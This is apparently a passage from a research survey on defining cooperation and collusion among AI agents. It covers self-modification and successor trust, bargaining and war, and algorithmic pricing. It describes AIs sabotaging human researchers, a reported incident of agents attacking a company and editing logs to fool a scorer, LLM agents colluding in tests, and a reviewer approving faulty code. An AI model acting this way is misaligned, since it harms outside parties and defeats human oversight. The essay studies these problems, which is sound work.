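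Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so the researchers again simulated populations in which successful programs spread (replicator dynamics). Every simulated population reached full cooperation at or above the threshold, and almost all settled on mutual defection below it. In a few narrow ranges below the threshold in the maps based on behaviour, populations kept cycling, and the probability of mutual cooperation averaged about 0.2.

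These clean thresholds assume that certain proofs of unknown length don't fit within DUPOC's search limit. If they do fit, full cooperation still occurs at high transparency, but at higher caution levels, cooperative equilibria also appear at some low levels of transparency and disappear at intermediate ones. More transparency therefore wouldn't always make cooperation easier. The programs are also much simpler than language models, so the exact thresholds probably wouldn't carry over.

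### Cooperating or merely correlated

Suppose two copies of a model play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and both choose C. One view is that their choices are merely correlated. The copies run the same program on the same input, so their choices match, just as two identical calculators give the same answer. Neither copy affects the other, and their choices would match just as reliably if both chose D.

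On the other view, they are cooperating if they choose C because they are alike. An agent that recognises its partner as a copy may reason that both will play C and get 3 or both will play D and get 1. It then chooses C for the sake of the joint result, even though it can't influence its partner.

Philosophers have long disputed whether this reasoning is sound. As Oesterheld and colleagues note, Steven Brams and David Lewis pointed out in the 1970s that a Prisoner's Dilemma against a similar opponent closely resembles Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a person can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the person to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Taking both boxes always adds $1,000 to whatever the closed box holds, but people who take only the closed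 box usually leave much richer. Similarly, D gives a higher payoff whatever the copy does, but copies that both play C do better than copies that both play D.

Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the dispute by analysing the principals' choices instead of the agents'. A principal who lowers its agent's threshold causes the other agent to defect more often. Two principals who both choose a threshold of 1 are therefore in an ordinary equilibrium that is better for both than mutual defection. The principals are cooperating under the definition based on better equilibria, whether or not the agents are.

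Researchers could help classify the agents themselves by leaving both policies unchanged and giving one agent a false reading that its partner is very different. A program that always plays C would still play C, so matching a copy of itself isn't evidence that it responds to its partner. A threshold agent would switch to D, which would show that its cooperation depends on what it learns about its partner. The experiment wouldn't show whether the agent cares about its partner's payoff, so the evidence would be weaker than Norman's definition of cooperation requires.

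Agents can also cooperate on the basis of similarity when their moves are uncorrelated. If both thresholds are 1/2 in the game with noisy readings, each agent plays C half the time. The noise is separate for each agent, so one agent's move in a given meeting doesn't help predict the other's. Each still averages a payoff of 2, compared with 1 under mutual defection, and neither principal can gain by lowering its threshold.

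## Agents that rewrite themselves or build successors

An agent can disclose its real program, in a form its partner can check, and still be running a different one by the time it acts. Developers update their agents, and some agents can modify themselves by changing their own code or building a successor to replace them. The definitions of cooperation discussed so far apply to games in which the players, the payoffs and, where source code matters, the programs are fixed, but self-modification can change all three.

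### What a proof about version 1 covers

Suppose agents A and B play the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A runs DUPOC, which cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. A reads version 1 of B's program, finds the proof and cooperates. Before moving, B replaces version 1 with version 2, which always defects, so A gets 0 and B gets 5. A's proof was correct about version 1, but B played version 2.

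A could instead look for a proof that B will play C whichever version it is running when they play. Such a proof may exist because version 1's code includes the rule by which B accepts or rejects updates. If version 1 rejects every update, the old proof is enough. If it accepts only updates that play C against A, version 2 will play C too, but version 2 may have a looser rule and accept a version 3 that defects. A's proof covers all later versions only if version 1 accepts only successors that play C and are just as strict about their own successors.

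Even this doesn't help if B doesn't control its updates. Developers decide when to replace most current agents, and B's code doesn't show what its developer will install next week.

B could also change its own payoffs. Suppose version 2 values playing C for its own sake, which adds 3 to its payoff whenever it does so. Playing C then gives it 6 against a cooperator, where D would give 5, and 3 against a defector, where D would give 1, so it always plays C. If A reads version 2 and can prove this, A plays C as well, and B gets 3 by version 1's standards. Version 1 gave up the chance to exploit A by making the change, but version 2 gives up nothing by playing C, and under Turner's inequalities it can't defect from mutual C. Whether B is showing restraint therefore depends on which version's payoffs an observer uses. B's change of preferences also worked as a commitment. In *Cooperation, Conflict,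 and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, Clifton (2020) expects self-modification to alter which commitments agents can credibly make.

The number of players can change too. If B makes nine copies of itself that all share its goal, Turner's sum may count B's interests ten times. B's gain of 2 from exploiting A would then add 20 to the total, while A's loss of 3 would still subtract 3. B's move would no longer count as a defection, although A would be just as badly off.

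### Slepnev's claim and the Löbian obstacle

Vladimir Slepnev argues in *Self-modification as a game theory problem* that cooperating with another agent and trusting one's own successor are the same problem. In both cases, an agent relies on something as powerful and complex as itself, which it can't fully understand. If Slepnev is right, a good theory of cooperation between AIs would also explain how an AI can safely modify itself, and neither problem could be much easier than the other. An agent could judge a proposed update with the same code it uses to judge an opponent.

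An agent that builds a successor faces a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving it safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. The builder can't check each of the successor's actions in advance, because the successor is supposed to think of better ones. The builder must instead prove that any action the successor proves safe really is safe. But by Löb's theorem, which also explains why two FairBots cooperate, a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove. The builder could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could approve only a still weaker one, and so on.

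Weaver (2013) notes in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* that a machine rewriting its own code has the same difficulty, because it can't even affirm that its reasoning before the change was sound. Weaver also describes earlier constructions that avoid the decline in deductive power. In these, each agent in an endless series can prove that it is justified in activating the next, and no agent's power falls below a set level.

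The obstacle also arises when an agent doesn't build a successor. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when they describe agents that can reason about their own reasoning. Most models of agency in game theory use one of these logics, so they can't describe such agents unless the logic is modified.

### A program that likes chocolate

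Slepnev reduces the successor problem to a small model in *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*. Someone asks a program X either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, Y, as its successor. In the second case, X can read Y's source code. X is a winner if it says yes to chocolate and so does every successor it accepts, every successor they accept, and so on. Otherwise X is a loser.

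All the programs below accept chocolate, but they differ in which successors they accept. Some use proofs in Peano Arithmetic, the axioms FairBot uses.

| X accepts Y if | Result | Counterpart in the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Wins, but can never change | Always defecting |
| Y is an exact copy of X | Wins, but rejects a copy with an added comment | CliqueBot |
| There is a proof that Y is a winner | Wins, but rejects itself | Simulating the opponent |
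| There is a proof that if X is a winner, so is Y | Loses, because it accepts every program | FairBot, copied too directly |
| There is a proof that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X | Wins, and accepts itself | FairBot, adapted |

In *Working through a small tiling result*, James Payor explains why the program in the third row rejects itself. To accept itself, it would need a proof that it is a winner, and therefore that every successor it accepts is a winner. Since it accepts whatever it can prove to be a winner, it would have to prove "if there is a proof that Y is a winner, then Y is a winner" for every Y, including a Y that refuses chocolate. By Löb's theorem, the axioms would then prove that this Y is a winner, which is false.

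The fourth program, X, tries to avoid this by assuming that it is itself a winner. It accepts Y exactly when the axioms prove the statement "if X is a winner, so is Y". A winner accepts only winners, so if X accepts Y, the statement is true. The axioms can prove this, which means they prove that if the statement has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the statement then has a proof, whatever Y is. X therefore accepts every program, including those that refuse chocolate.

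The fifth program works because it counts steps. A program loses in one step if it refuses chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a successor that refuses chocolate, and so on. X can't lose in one step, because it accepts chocolate. Any Y it accepts therefore can't lose in one step either, provided that the axioms prove only true statements. That means X can't lose in two steps, so Y can't either, and the same argument covers every larger number of steps. The trick that ruined the fourth program fails here because X accepting Y implies only that Y is safe for one step fewer than X, and X's rule requires more than that. X also accepts itself, since it can't lose in fewer steps than itself.

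Payor's own fix changes the definition of a good program. A good program takes the chocolate, and for every successor it accepts, there is a proof that the successor is also good in this sense. The program then only has to show that such a proof will exist for any successor it accepts, which follows directly from its rule. This version accepts itself and everything the third program accepted. But it rejects a harmless program that looks for a proof that a proof exists, and Payor calls the approach brittle.

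If we replace accepting chocolate with playing C, the fifth rule is the kind that A needs to find in version 1 of B. The table supports Slepnev's claim, because the rules for accepting a successor have close counterparts among strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma. But the fourth row counts against a simple version of the claim, because copying FairBot's method directly produced a program that accepts anything. A solution to one problem may therefore need considerable work before it solves the other.

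### How much of the claim survives

One objection is that a builder can inspect its successor's real code, whereas a stranger may disclose fake code. In the discussion of Slepnev's post, one participant added that the builder also gains a large advantage from testing the successor in a simulated environment, if the successor starts with no memories of the outside world. But the participant also said that most of the values a builder might want to pass on refer to the world, so it is hard to convey them without also conveying information about it.

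The objection shows that forgery is mainly a problem with strangers, but it doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle, which arises even when the builder has the complete and genuine code. Inspection also doesn't help much if the successor is a large neural network whose weights nobody can interpret.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) define trust as follows: one agent at a given moment trusts another if, given the opportunity, it wouldn't prefer to modify the other agent. The other agent can be a stranger or the same agent at a later time. They study agents that maximise expected payoffs instead of looking for proofs of safety, because Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning.

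One of their examples shows that a single agent can have trouble cooperating with itself. An agent chooses a red or a green button, loses its memory of the choice, learns that this is its second turn and chooses again. It gets $10 if it chose green both times, $5 if it chose red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self will choose green with probability *p*, its expected payoff is 10*p* for green and 5(1 − *p*) for red, so it should choose green only if *p* is above 1/3. An agent that expects its other self to choose red will choose red too, much as a hunter in the stag hunt goes after hare if he expects the other hunter to do so.

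Demski and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, an agent of this kind has no reason to modify itself. They assume that each modification can change only one of the agent's responses, and that the agent can judge how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is. They compare the second assumption to knowing in advance how good one's next chess move will be.

A probabilistic approach also has to keep small risks from adding up, so it isn't enough for each version to be about as reliable as the last. If each new version has a 1% chance of dropping an agreement, the agreement has only about a 37% chance of surviving 100 updates. If the risk instead starts at 1% and halves with every update, the agreement has about a 98% chance of lasting forever.

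Their definition of trust also shows where Slepnev's parallel fails. Two FairBots cooperate and get 3 each, but either player would get 5 if it could rewrite the other's program to cooperate unconditionally and then defect. They cooperate without trusting each other in this sense. A builder that could give its successor exactly its own goals would have no such conflict, because the same outcomes would be good for both. Slepnev's claim is therefore mostly right about predicting another agent, but a theory of successors that share their builder's goals wouldn't explain how two agents with different goals should divide what they gain.

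### Two agents become one

Merging two AIs, as in the proposal that they build a joint successor and then shut down, raises both problems. Until the shutdown, the AIs seem to be cooperating, since each contributes to a successor that serves both their goals, and both do better than they would by fighting. But if they follow the advice to design the process so that any deviation helps the other side, neither can gain by holding anything back. They then have no defection to pass up, so they aren't cooperating under Turner's definition. After the shutdown, only the successor remains, and although it may still serve both sets of goals, it has no other agent to cooperate with.

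Whether the original agents have been replaced or continue in the merged agent depends on what a successor must preserve. If it must preserve their goals in full, both have been replaced. In the chocolate model, the merged agent would resemble a successor that takes chocolate only half the time, and every winning program has to refuse such a successor. An AI that agrees to merge needs a more flexible rule that compares the merged agent with what would happen without a deal.

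Participants in the discussion disagreed about whether a merged agent could have a coherent goal. One said that utility functions, which assign a payoff to every outcome, can't be combined. Another answered that the agents could use a weighted sum and set the weights by bargaining. The sceptic is right that preferences alone don't determine the weights, which is also true in Turner's definition. But bargaining can settle the weights, since the agents only need to agree on one sum.

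But a weighted sum can produce results that neither side intended. Suppose one AI wants paperclips, the other wants staples, and they have 100 units of metal, each enough for one paperclip or one staple. They agree on weights of 0.6 for paperclips and 0.4 for staples. If each AI's payoff is the number of items it wants, the merged agent makes 100 paperclips and no staples, because every unit of metal counts for more as a paperclip. If each AI's payoff is the logarithm of that number, so each additional item adds less, the same weights produce 60 paperclips and 40 staples. AIs with payoffs of the first kind would have to specify the division of the metal in the merged agent's design, or draw lots for the metal.

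Threats would also affect the weights. The participant who proposed the merger said that if the paperclip AI could destroy half of what the other valued, the merged agent would give paperclips more priority. This resembles the effect of sabotage on Kalai and Kalai's coco value. Another participant objected that such a rule rewards an AI for building weapons before it negotiates. The reply was that neither AI needs to build them, because the two can take account of what each could build when they bargain. That works only if each side can tell what the other could really do, and both have a reason to exaggerate their abilities.

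### Why rational agents might fight

The same participant believed that sufficiently rational agents would never go to war, since they could agree on the likely outcome and divide the resources accordingly. *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, began with a similar puzzle about states. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* illustrates the puzzle with a country called Strongland that has an 80% chance of beating Weakville. If the land at stake is worth 100 and war costs each side 10, Strongland can expect 70 from fighting and Weakville 10. Any peaceful split that gives Strongland between 70 and 90 is better for both than war.

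Fearon found two main reasons why rational states might still fight. One is that they have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. A strong country may be unable to prove its strength safely, as in the example of the inspectors and the weak point, and a weak one can bluff. The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides would prefer a deal to fighting but at least one couldn't be relied on to keep it.

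Fearon also considered stakes that can't be divided. Clifton presents a reply from the political scientist Robert Powell. If both sides agree that Strongland would win a war 80% of the time, they can draw lots with those odds and avoid the losses of a war. But drawing lots also requires both sides to commit to accepting the result. If Strongland fights whenever it loses the draw, it ends up with the land 96% of the time.

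*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why a shift in power makes commitment difficult. The side growing stronger must promise its rival a share of future gains, but once it is strong enough, it may want to break the promise. The rival foresees this and uses its power while it still has it.

An AI that is about to upgrade itself could shift the balance of power and give a rival reason to attack first. Suppose A and B compete for a resource that yields 100 now and another 100 after B's upgrade. Each loses 20 if they fight, and the winner takes everything from then on. A would win a war now with a probability of 80%, so A expects 160 − 20 = 140 from war and B expects 40 − 20 = 20. Both would prefer a deal that gave A the first 100 and half of the second, for totals of 150 and 50. But after the upgrade, A would win only 10% of the time and would expect −10 from fighting, so B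 could keep all of the second 100 even if it had promised to share. A can therefore count on at most 100 from peace, which is less than the 140 it expects from war, so it attacks.

Self-modification creates this problem but may also solve it. B could build its upgraded version while A watches and include a commitment to give A its share. But A would have to check that the commitment binds every later version, which raises the problem of version 1 and version 2 again.

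Observation can also keep the peace through deterrence. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro describes work with Alexandre Debs on states that grow stronger through military investment. If rivals can see the investment decision perfectly, a state knows that a large investment would provoke an attack, so it doesn't invest and there is no war. In the example, B could give up the upgrade and offer A 75 in each period. A would then get 150 instead of the 140 it expects from attacking, and B would get 50 instead of 20. Both gain from the peace, but B holds back because it fears attack, so whether they are cooperating depends on the definition.

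Fearon treats each state as a single actor, an assumption that may fit AI systems poorly. A company, its current model and the next version could all have different interests, and a conflict might benefit one at another's expense.

### Reasons not to build a successor

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AIs capable of improving themselves would have good reason not to. The paper applies familiar concerns about humans building powerful AI to an AI building a more powerful one. Suppose AI1's goal is to make paperclips, and only those it makes itself count. If it builds a more capable AI2 with a copy of that goal, only AI2's own paperclips will count for AI2, so AI1 will have created a stronger competitor for the same metal.

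AI1 could try to avoid this by having AI2 optimise the same objective function, or by retraining itself to become AI2. Salib thinks this would fail too, because an AI may learn goals that differ from what its training rewarded. In one experiment, an AI got a reward for opening chests and needed a key for each. In training there were always more chests than keys, so it learned to collect every key. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest.

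AI1 might similarly learn to value bending metal into paperclips, while AI2 discovers that casting them is faster and learns to value casting. AI2 would make more paperclips but fail by AI1's standards. AI1 can copy its objective function, but its learned goals are spread across billions of parameters that it can't interpret. Salib concludes that AI1 should neither create AI2 nor become it. This also weakens the objection to Slepnev's claim, because a builder that can't read its own goals can hardly check whether its successor shares them.

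Salib's conclusion depends on the order in which an AI learns to improve itself, to recognise the risk, and to align a successor with its goals. An AI that learned alignment first could safely improve itself right away. Salib expects recognising the risk to be easiest and alignment hardest, and so predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability while AIs wait for a solution to alignment, at least if they can influence whether they are improved.

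So far, developers have decided whether to build successor models. Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* quotes Anthropic's documentation for its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, which refers to recent models' ability to speed up their own development. The models do this work for a company that wants better models, so it doesn't refute Salib's argument about incentives. But it means that a model's reasons for avoiding a successor may have little effect on whether one is built.

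If Salib is right, other agents should be wary of promises that an AI makes on its successor's behalf. An AI that can't pass on its goals may not be able to pass on its agreements either, even if it intends to. A narrow promise might be easier to pass on than a whole set of goals, for example if AI1 leaves the agreed payments to a short script that its successor can't override.

A promise not to upgrade would be easier to believe, because an AI that fears its own successor has a reason to keep the promise. In the example of A and B, such a promise from B would remove A's reason to attack. But once B learned to align its successors, it could upgrade without fear and would lose its reason for restraint. It could then make reliable promises on its successors' behalf, but A would have to learn about them in time.

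AIs that all wanted to avoid self-improvement might still improve themselves for fear that others would do so first. Salib notes that this situation may be a stag hunt, with one equilibrium in which everyone builds more powerful AI and another in which nobody does. AIs might reach the second, better one more easily than humans would, because there would be few of them at first and they might be able to read one another's code. Salib suggests that they might then work together to stop humans from building more capable models, for instance by corrupting researchers' data and adding bugs to their code.

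## When cooperation counts as collusion

If AIs worked together to sabotage human researchers, as Salib imagines, they would be cooperating, but most people would call it collusion. Collusion is cooperation that is unwanted because it harms others or defeats the purpose of the system the parties work in. An observer has to consider people outside the group to apply the word, and most definitions of cooperation don't mention them.

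The 1996 panel's airline example is a mild case. Two airlines agree to link their routes and both gain, while a third loses business to them. All three panellists' definitions count this as cooperation. We could instead define cooperation to require that nobody else ends up worse off, but very little would then qualify, since almost any successful partnership takes business from somebody. Alternatively, we could say that the two airlines cooperate whatever happens to the third, and ask separately whether anyone should object.

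### Two sellers and their buyers

Any definition that adds up payoffs has to specify whose payoffs to add. This choice is easy to see in a small market from *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025). Two sellers each pick a whole-number price from 0 to 6. The number of units sold is 6 minus the lower price. The cheaper seller makes all the sales, or each makes half if the prices are equal. Neither seller has any costs.

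If both charge 3, they sell three units in total and make 4.5 each, the most they can make together. The buyers gain too, because some of them would have paid more than 3. If the lowest price is *p*, the buyers' total gain is (6 − *p*)²/2.

| Prices | First seller | Second seller | Buyers | Sellers' total | Total with buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 13.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
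| 1 and 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 5 | 17.5 |

Suppose both sellers charge 3 and the first drops to 2. Its own profit rises from 4.5 to 8, while the sellers' total profit falls from 9 to 8. If Turner's weighted sum includes only the sellers, undercutting is a defection and keeping the price at 3 is cooperation. If the buyers count equally, the sum rises from 13.5 to 16, so undercutting is not a defection. The same is true whenever the buyers have at least two sevenths of the sellers' weight.

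Including the buyers still doesn't make the high price a defection, because Turner's inequalities cover only one player's switch at a time. When both sellers charge 1, a seller that raises its price alone loses all its customers, so the sellers can profit at the buyers' expense only if both raise their prices.

The definition based on better equilibria has the same problem with outsiders. Suppose the sellers meet repeatedly, and each charges 3 until the other undercuts, then charges 1 forever. This is an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least 7/11. Both sellers prefer it to charging 1 in every round, so by this definition they are cooperating. But the buyers' gain falls from 12.5 to 4.5 per round. If the buyers count as players too, the change is not a Pareto improvement, and the sellers are no longer cooperating.

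### Definitions with a victim

*Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, 2023) defines collusion by what a group does to somebody else. People usually take collusion to involve a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a mutual benefit at others' expense. Foxabbott and colleagues keep only the last of these, because the harm is the same whether or not the agents are secretive, and because they don't want to assume that artificial systems have intentions. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) restates this definition and the reasoning behind it.

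The definition compares two joint policies, π and π′, each of which specifies how every agent behaves. Let *C* be a group of at least two colluders and *V* a separate group of at least one victim. Then π′ is weakly collusive relative to π if

*Uʲ*(π′) > *Uʲ*(π) for every colluder *j* in *C*, and

*Uⁱ*(π′) < *Uⁱ*(π) for every victim *i* in *V*

where *U* is an agent's expected payoff. It is strongly collusive if π and π′ are also both Nash equilibria.

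Relative to a price of 1, a shared price of 3 is weakly collusive, with the buyers as victims. It isn't strongly collusive in a single round, because either seller could gain by undercutting. It becomes strongly collusive if the sellers meet repeatedly, use the strategy described above, and have at least a 7/11 chance of another round.

The result depends on the baseline. A shared price of 0 is also an equilibrium, since a seller that raises its price alone still earns nothing. Relative to that baseline, a price of 1 gives each seller 2.5 instead of nothing and cuts the buyers' gain from 18 to 12.5, so ordinary competition would count as strongly collusive. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) uses the Nash equilibrium as the baseline, which helps only when there is one obvious equilibrium. Another problem is that the airlines' link counts as weakly collusive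 relative to running separate routes, because both airlines gain and the third loses.

Rose and colleagues wanted a definition for detecting collusion among language-model agents, and found this one unsuitable. It requires an observer to know every agent's payoffs, but language models may not have coherent preferences. The strong form also assumes that the agents are strategic enough for Nash equilibrium to be meaningful. The definition fixes which agents are colluders and which are victims, although an agent may change sides during a task. It can also count agents as colluding when they don't communicate, which Rose and colleagues would call mere coordination.

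They illustrate the problem with payoffs using a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, during a test, coordinated attacks on the company Hugging Face. The attacks harmed Hugging Face but left no agent worse off, and it is hard to say that any agent was better off, except by the goals OpenAI had set for the test. This objection is only partly convincing, because an analyst could add Hugging Face to the game as a victim and assign the payoffs from outside, as economists do when they use profits. But the analyst would then be deciding what counts as a benefit to the agents.

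In the definition that Rose and colleagues propose, a group of two or more agents colludes at a given time if it meets three conditions:

- The members have communicated with one another, possibly through intermediaries or by observing one another's past actions.
- This communication has led each of them to take a harmful action.
- For each acting member, there is some communication without which it would not have taken that action.

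Checking the last condition means rerunning events with a message removed, which is often impossible. So in practice they drop that condition and require only a correlation between the communication and the harmful actions.

This version doesn't require payoffs, but someone outside the group, such as the platform's operator, has to say which actions are harmful. If the operator doesn't object to linked routes, the airlines aren't colluding. The communication condition may also exclude less than it seems to. Two sellers that watch each other's prices have communicated in this sense, even if they never exchange a message.

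### Measuring the damage to a joint task

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* defines AI collusion more briefly, as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. This definition includes cooperation between agents that aren't competing. Suppose a developer has one agent write code and another review it, and the reviewer approves faulty code because both agents want the project finished. Their interests agree completely, unlike those of competitors forming a cartel, but the developer has lost the check that the reviewer was supposed to provide. The definition doesn't include a way to measure how unwanted the cooperation is.

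Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, offer one for teams with an agreed task. Their framework scores the whole team's result with a function *F*, and calls a coalition *S* of at least two agents Δ-collusive if

*F*(*x**) − *F*(*x̃*_S, *x̄*_−S) ≥ Δ

Here *x** is the best set of choices for the whole team, *x̃*_S is the coalition's choices, and *x̄*_−S is the others' choices, held at a baseline. If the best possible schedule scores 100 and the coalition's choices reduce the score to 88, the coalition is collusive when Δ is 10 but not when it is 15.

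Two honest but incompetent agents could easily cause the same shortfall. Nakamura and colleagues reduce this problem by using the team's result under normal operation as the baseline instead of the ideal result. They also measure coalition advantage by comparing agents' regret, which is how much more an agent could have earned by changing only its own choice. If the coalition's members have an average regret of 1 and the other agents an average of 4, the coalition's advantage is 3.

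They tested 19 language models on tasks of this kind, including scheduling meetings, allocating software jobs and transferring hospital patients. In each team, two agents got a private channel in addition to the public one. Some pairs had only their ordinary instructions, while others were told to maximise their own joint reward. GPT-5.4 read the messages and rated them for collusion from 0 to 5. The table compares these teams with teams that had no private channel.

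| Number of models in which | Ordinary instructions | Told to favour the pair |
|---|---|---|
| The pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| The collusion rating rose by at least one point | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Nakamura and colleagues describe the 11 models as showing unprompted collusion. The evidence for this is weak, because they counted any increase, and random variation alone would produce one in about half the models. They also acknowledge that the private channel gave the pair more opportunity to communicate, so they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from that of extra messages. The results for pairs instructed to favour themselves are much clearer.

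The agents' messages often didn't match their actions. Across the 19 models, the ratings had a weak negative correlation with the pair's advantage (−0.24 with ordinary instructions and −0.14 with the others). Some agents planned to collude but then often chose actions that weren't collusive, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Under a definition that requires harm, these agents only attempted to collude.

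The definitions also lead to different conclusions about the hospital task. Coalitions that included the agent controlling the supplies usually gained an advantage when told to serve themselves, but the team's overall regret, on a normalised scale, stayed between 0.04 and 0.09, about the same as for honest teams. A test based only on the team's total score would miss them. Coalitions of the same kind raised overall regret to between 0.16 and 0.3 when told to damage the joint result even at their own expense. They were then Δ-collusive for any Δ below the damage they did. But if the members themselves lost, they weren't colluding under the definition of Foxabbott and colleagues, which requires every colluder to benefit.

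### Explicit and tacit collusion

In law, how sellers arrived at a price can matter more than the harm it causes. Collusion is explicit if the parties communicate to reach an agreement, and tacit if they only watch and respond to each other. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, requires an agreement. The American Antitrust Institute (2025) gives *United States v. Topkins* as the main example of explicit collusion by algorithm. In that case, a seller of posters on Amazon pleaded guilty to fixing prices with competitors, using computer code to carry out the scheme.

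If two poster sellers never spoke, and each kept its price at 3 for fear of starting a price war, their customers would pay just as much. But Sethi (2026) explains in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that US law generally permits this, for two reasons. Similar prices are weak evidence of coordination, because each seller may have responded independently to the same market conditions. And even if a court were sure the sellers had coordinated, it would have to set prices itself or restrict their publication, either of which would probably do more harm than good.

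Pricing algorithms make this distinction hard to apply because they can keep prices high without any conversation. Sethi discusses three ways this can happen. Programmers may separately write rules that match a rival's high prices and punish its low ones. Learning algorithms may discover such strategies themselves, perhaps without anyone intending it. Or competitors may separately hire the same pricing service.

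A US appeals court considered the last of these in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group*, a 2025 case about hotels that licensed the same price-recommendation software. The court said the hotels would undoubtedly break the law if they agreed among themselves to follow the recommendations, but held that buying the software separately did not establish an agreement. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision. Two groups of hotels could therefore use the same program and charge the same rates, and only the group that had agreed to follow the recommendations would be liable.

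Evidence from German petrol stations suggests that interaction between pricing algorithms can raise margins. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations after they adopted pricing software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) adds that margins rose only when both competitors had adopted it. If the software had simply been better at judging demand, margins should have risen somewhat even when only one station adopted it.

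Sethi argues that neither reason for permitting tacit collusion applies to algorithms. Experts can read a program's rules, or run a learning algorithm in a simulated market to see whether it punishes low prices. They can also check whether the average price charged by a shared pricing service's customers rises as more customers join. A court could then ban the harmful feature without setting any prices. The simulated test may be less reliable than this suggests, because its result can depend on which opponent the algorithm faces. Carissimo and colleagues cite earlier work in which algorithms that had learned to collude with one another returned to competitive prices when paired with new opponents.

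Carissimo and colleagues doubt that the collusion is tacit. They treated the choice of an algorithm's learning settings as a game between designers, and simulated a million pairs of settings in the market with prices from 0 to 6. When each designer's settings were the best response to the other's, prices ended up only slightly above the competitive level. Very high prices required settings that the designers wouldn't have chosen independently. They conclude that such prices require explicit collusion, among the designers if not among the algorithms. But a single company that supplies both algorithms could choose the settings for both, so the sellers still wouldn't need to talk. The result also covers only one simple kind of learning. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) prove that one large class of learning agents never colludes in markets of this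 type, while some agents of another common kind can.

Prices can be high without even tacit collusion. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, argues that collusion requires every party to be complicit and to have had a reasonable alternative that wasn't collusive. Suppose the first seller in the small market charges 1 on a random 60% of days and 4 on the rest, whatever the second seller does. The second seller's best response is to charge 3 and sell only on the other 40% of days. The first then averages 3 and the second 3.6, compared with 2.5 each if both charged 1, while the buyers' average gain falls from 12.5 to 9.3.

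Relative to a price of 1, this outcome is weakly collusive, because both sellers gain and the buyers lose. Hartline doesn't consider it collusion, because the second seller has only found the best price for the demand it faces, as any good pricing algorithm should. Hartline still considers the outcome non-competitive and would regulate the first seller. The buyers lose either way, but a court needs the distinction to decide whom to hold responsible.

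### Whether collusion is a different thing

A 2026 LessWrong post argues in its title that *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like*. In its main example, an AI agent tries to hack a data centre, but a monitoring program catches it and alerts a human, who shuts the agent down. From the agent's point of view, the monitor and the human have worked together to its detriment. Foxabbott and colleagues' definition fits this case as well as it fits a cartel. The post concludes that it is hard to train AIs to coordinate on wanted tasks without also making them able to coordinate on unwanted ones.

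That argument is persuasive about abilities. Duclaux and colleagues likewise use mutual cooperation between programs as a model of collusion, and their proofs are the same whichever word we use. But the word "like" makes the difference sound more arbitrary than it is. The buyers' loss when the price rises from 1 to 3 is as measurable as the sellers' gain. Two observers can agree on both numbers and still disagree about whether the loss matters.

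Some commenters on the post replied that collusion is a secret agreement, so agents are colluding if they want to hide what they are doing and cooperating if they are happy to tell an outsider. The post's author answered that friends plan a surprise birthday party in secret without colluding, unless perhaps the guest of honour would hate it. The incident involving Hugging Face may be one case of collusion that wasn't secret. People widely described OpenAI's agents as colluding, although investigators found that they only rarely seemed motivated to evade detection by humans. The author acknowledged that the agents had also tried to edit records of their actions, but said the investigators had concluded that this was meant to fool an automated scorer, not humans. One commenter objected that agents that schemed to delete logs of their activity must have wanted secrecy. The petrol stations are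 a clearer example of collusion without secrecy, since they display their prices to everyone.

Secrecy works better as evidence of collusion than as a definition of it. People who expect others to object to what they are doing have a reason to hide it, but people may also hide things for harmless reasons, and some harmful cooperation doesn't need to be hidden.

Rule-breaking is more promising, because it explains why the airlines seem innocent and the poster sellers don't. Another commenter proposed that collusion is cooperation that society disapproves of. Friends who improve a business plan together may harm its competitors, but society treats that as fair. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing*, a post on AI evaluation, similarly says that an agent colludes if interacting with other agents causes it to depart from its assigned role. The code reviewer that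 approves its partner's faulty work fits this definition. As worded, the definition also covers a reviewer that another agent has tricked, but few people would say that the tricked reviewer had colluded.

The problem with defining collusion by rules is that the same conduct can become collusion when the rules change. If a legislature banned shared pricing software, hotels that kept using it would start colluding under that definition. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that existing law may not yet cover some forms of AI collusion, so a definition based on law alone would also miss harms that lawmakers haven't considered.

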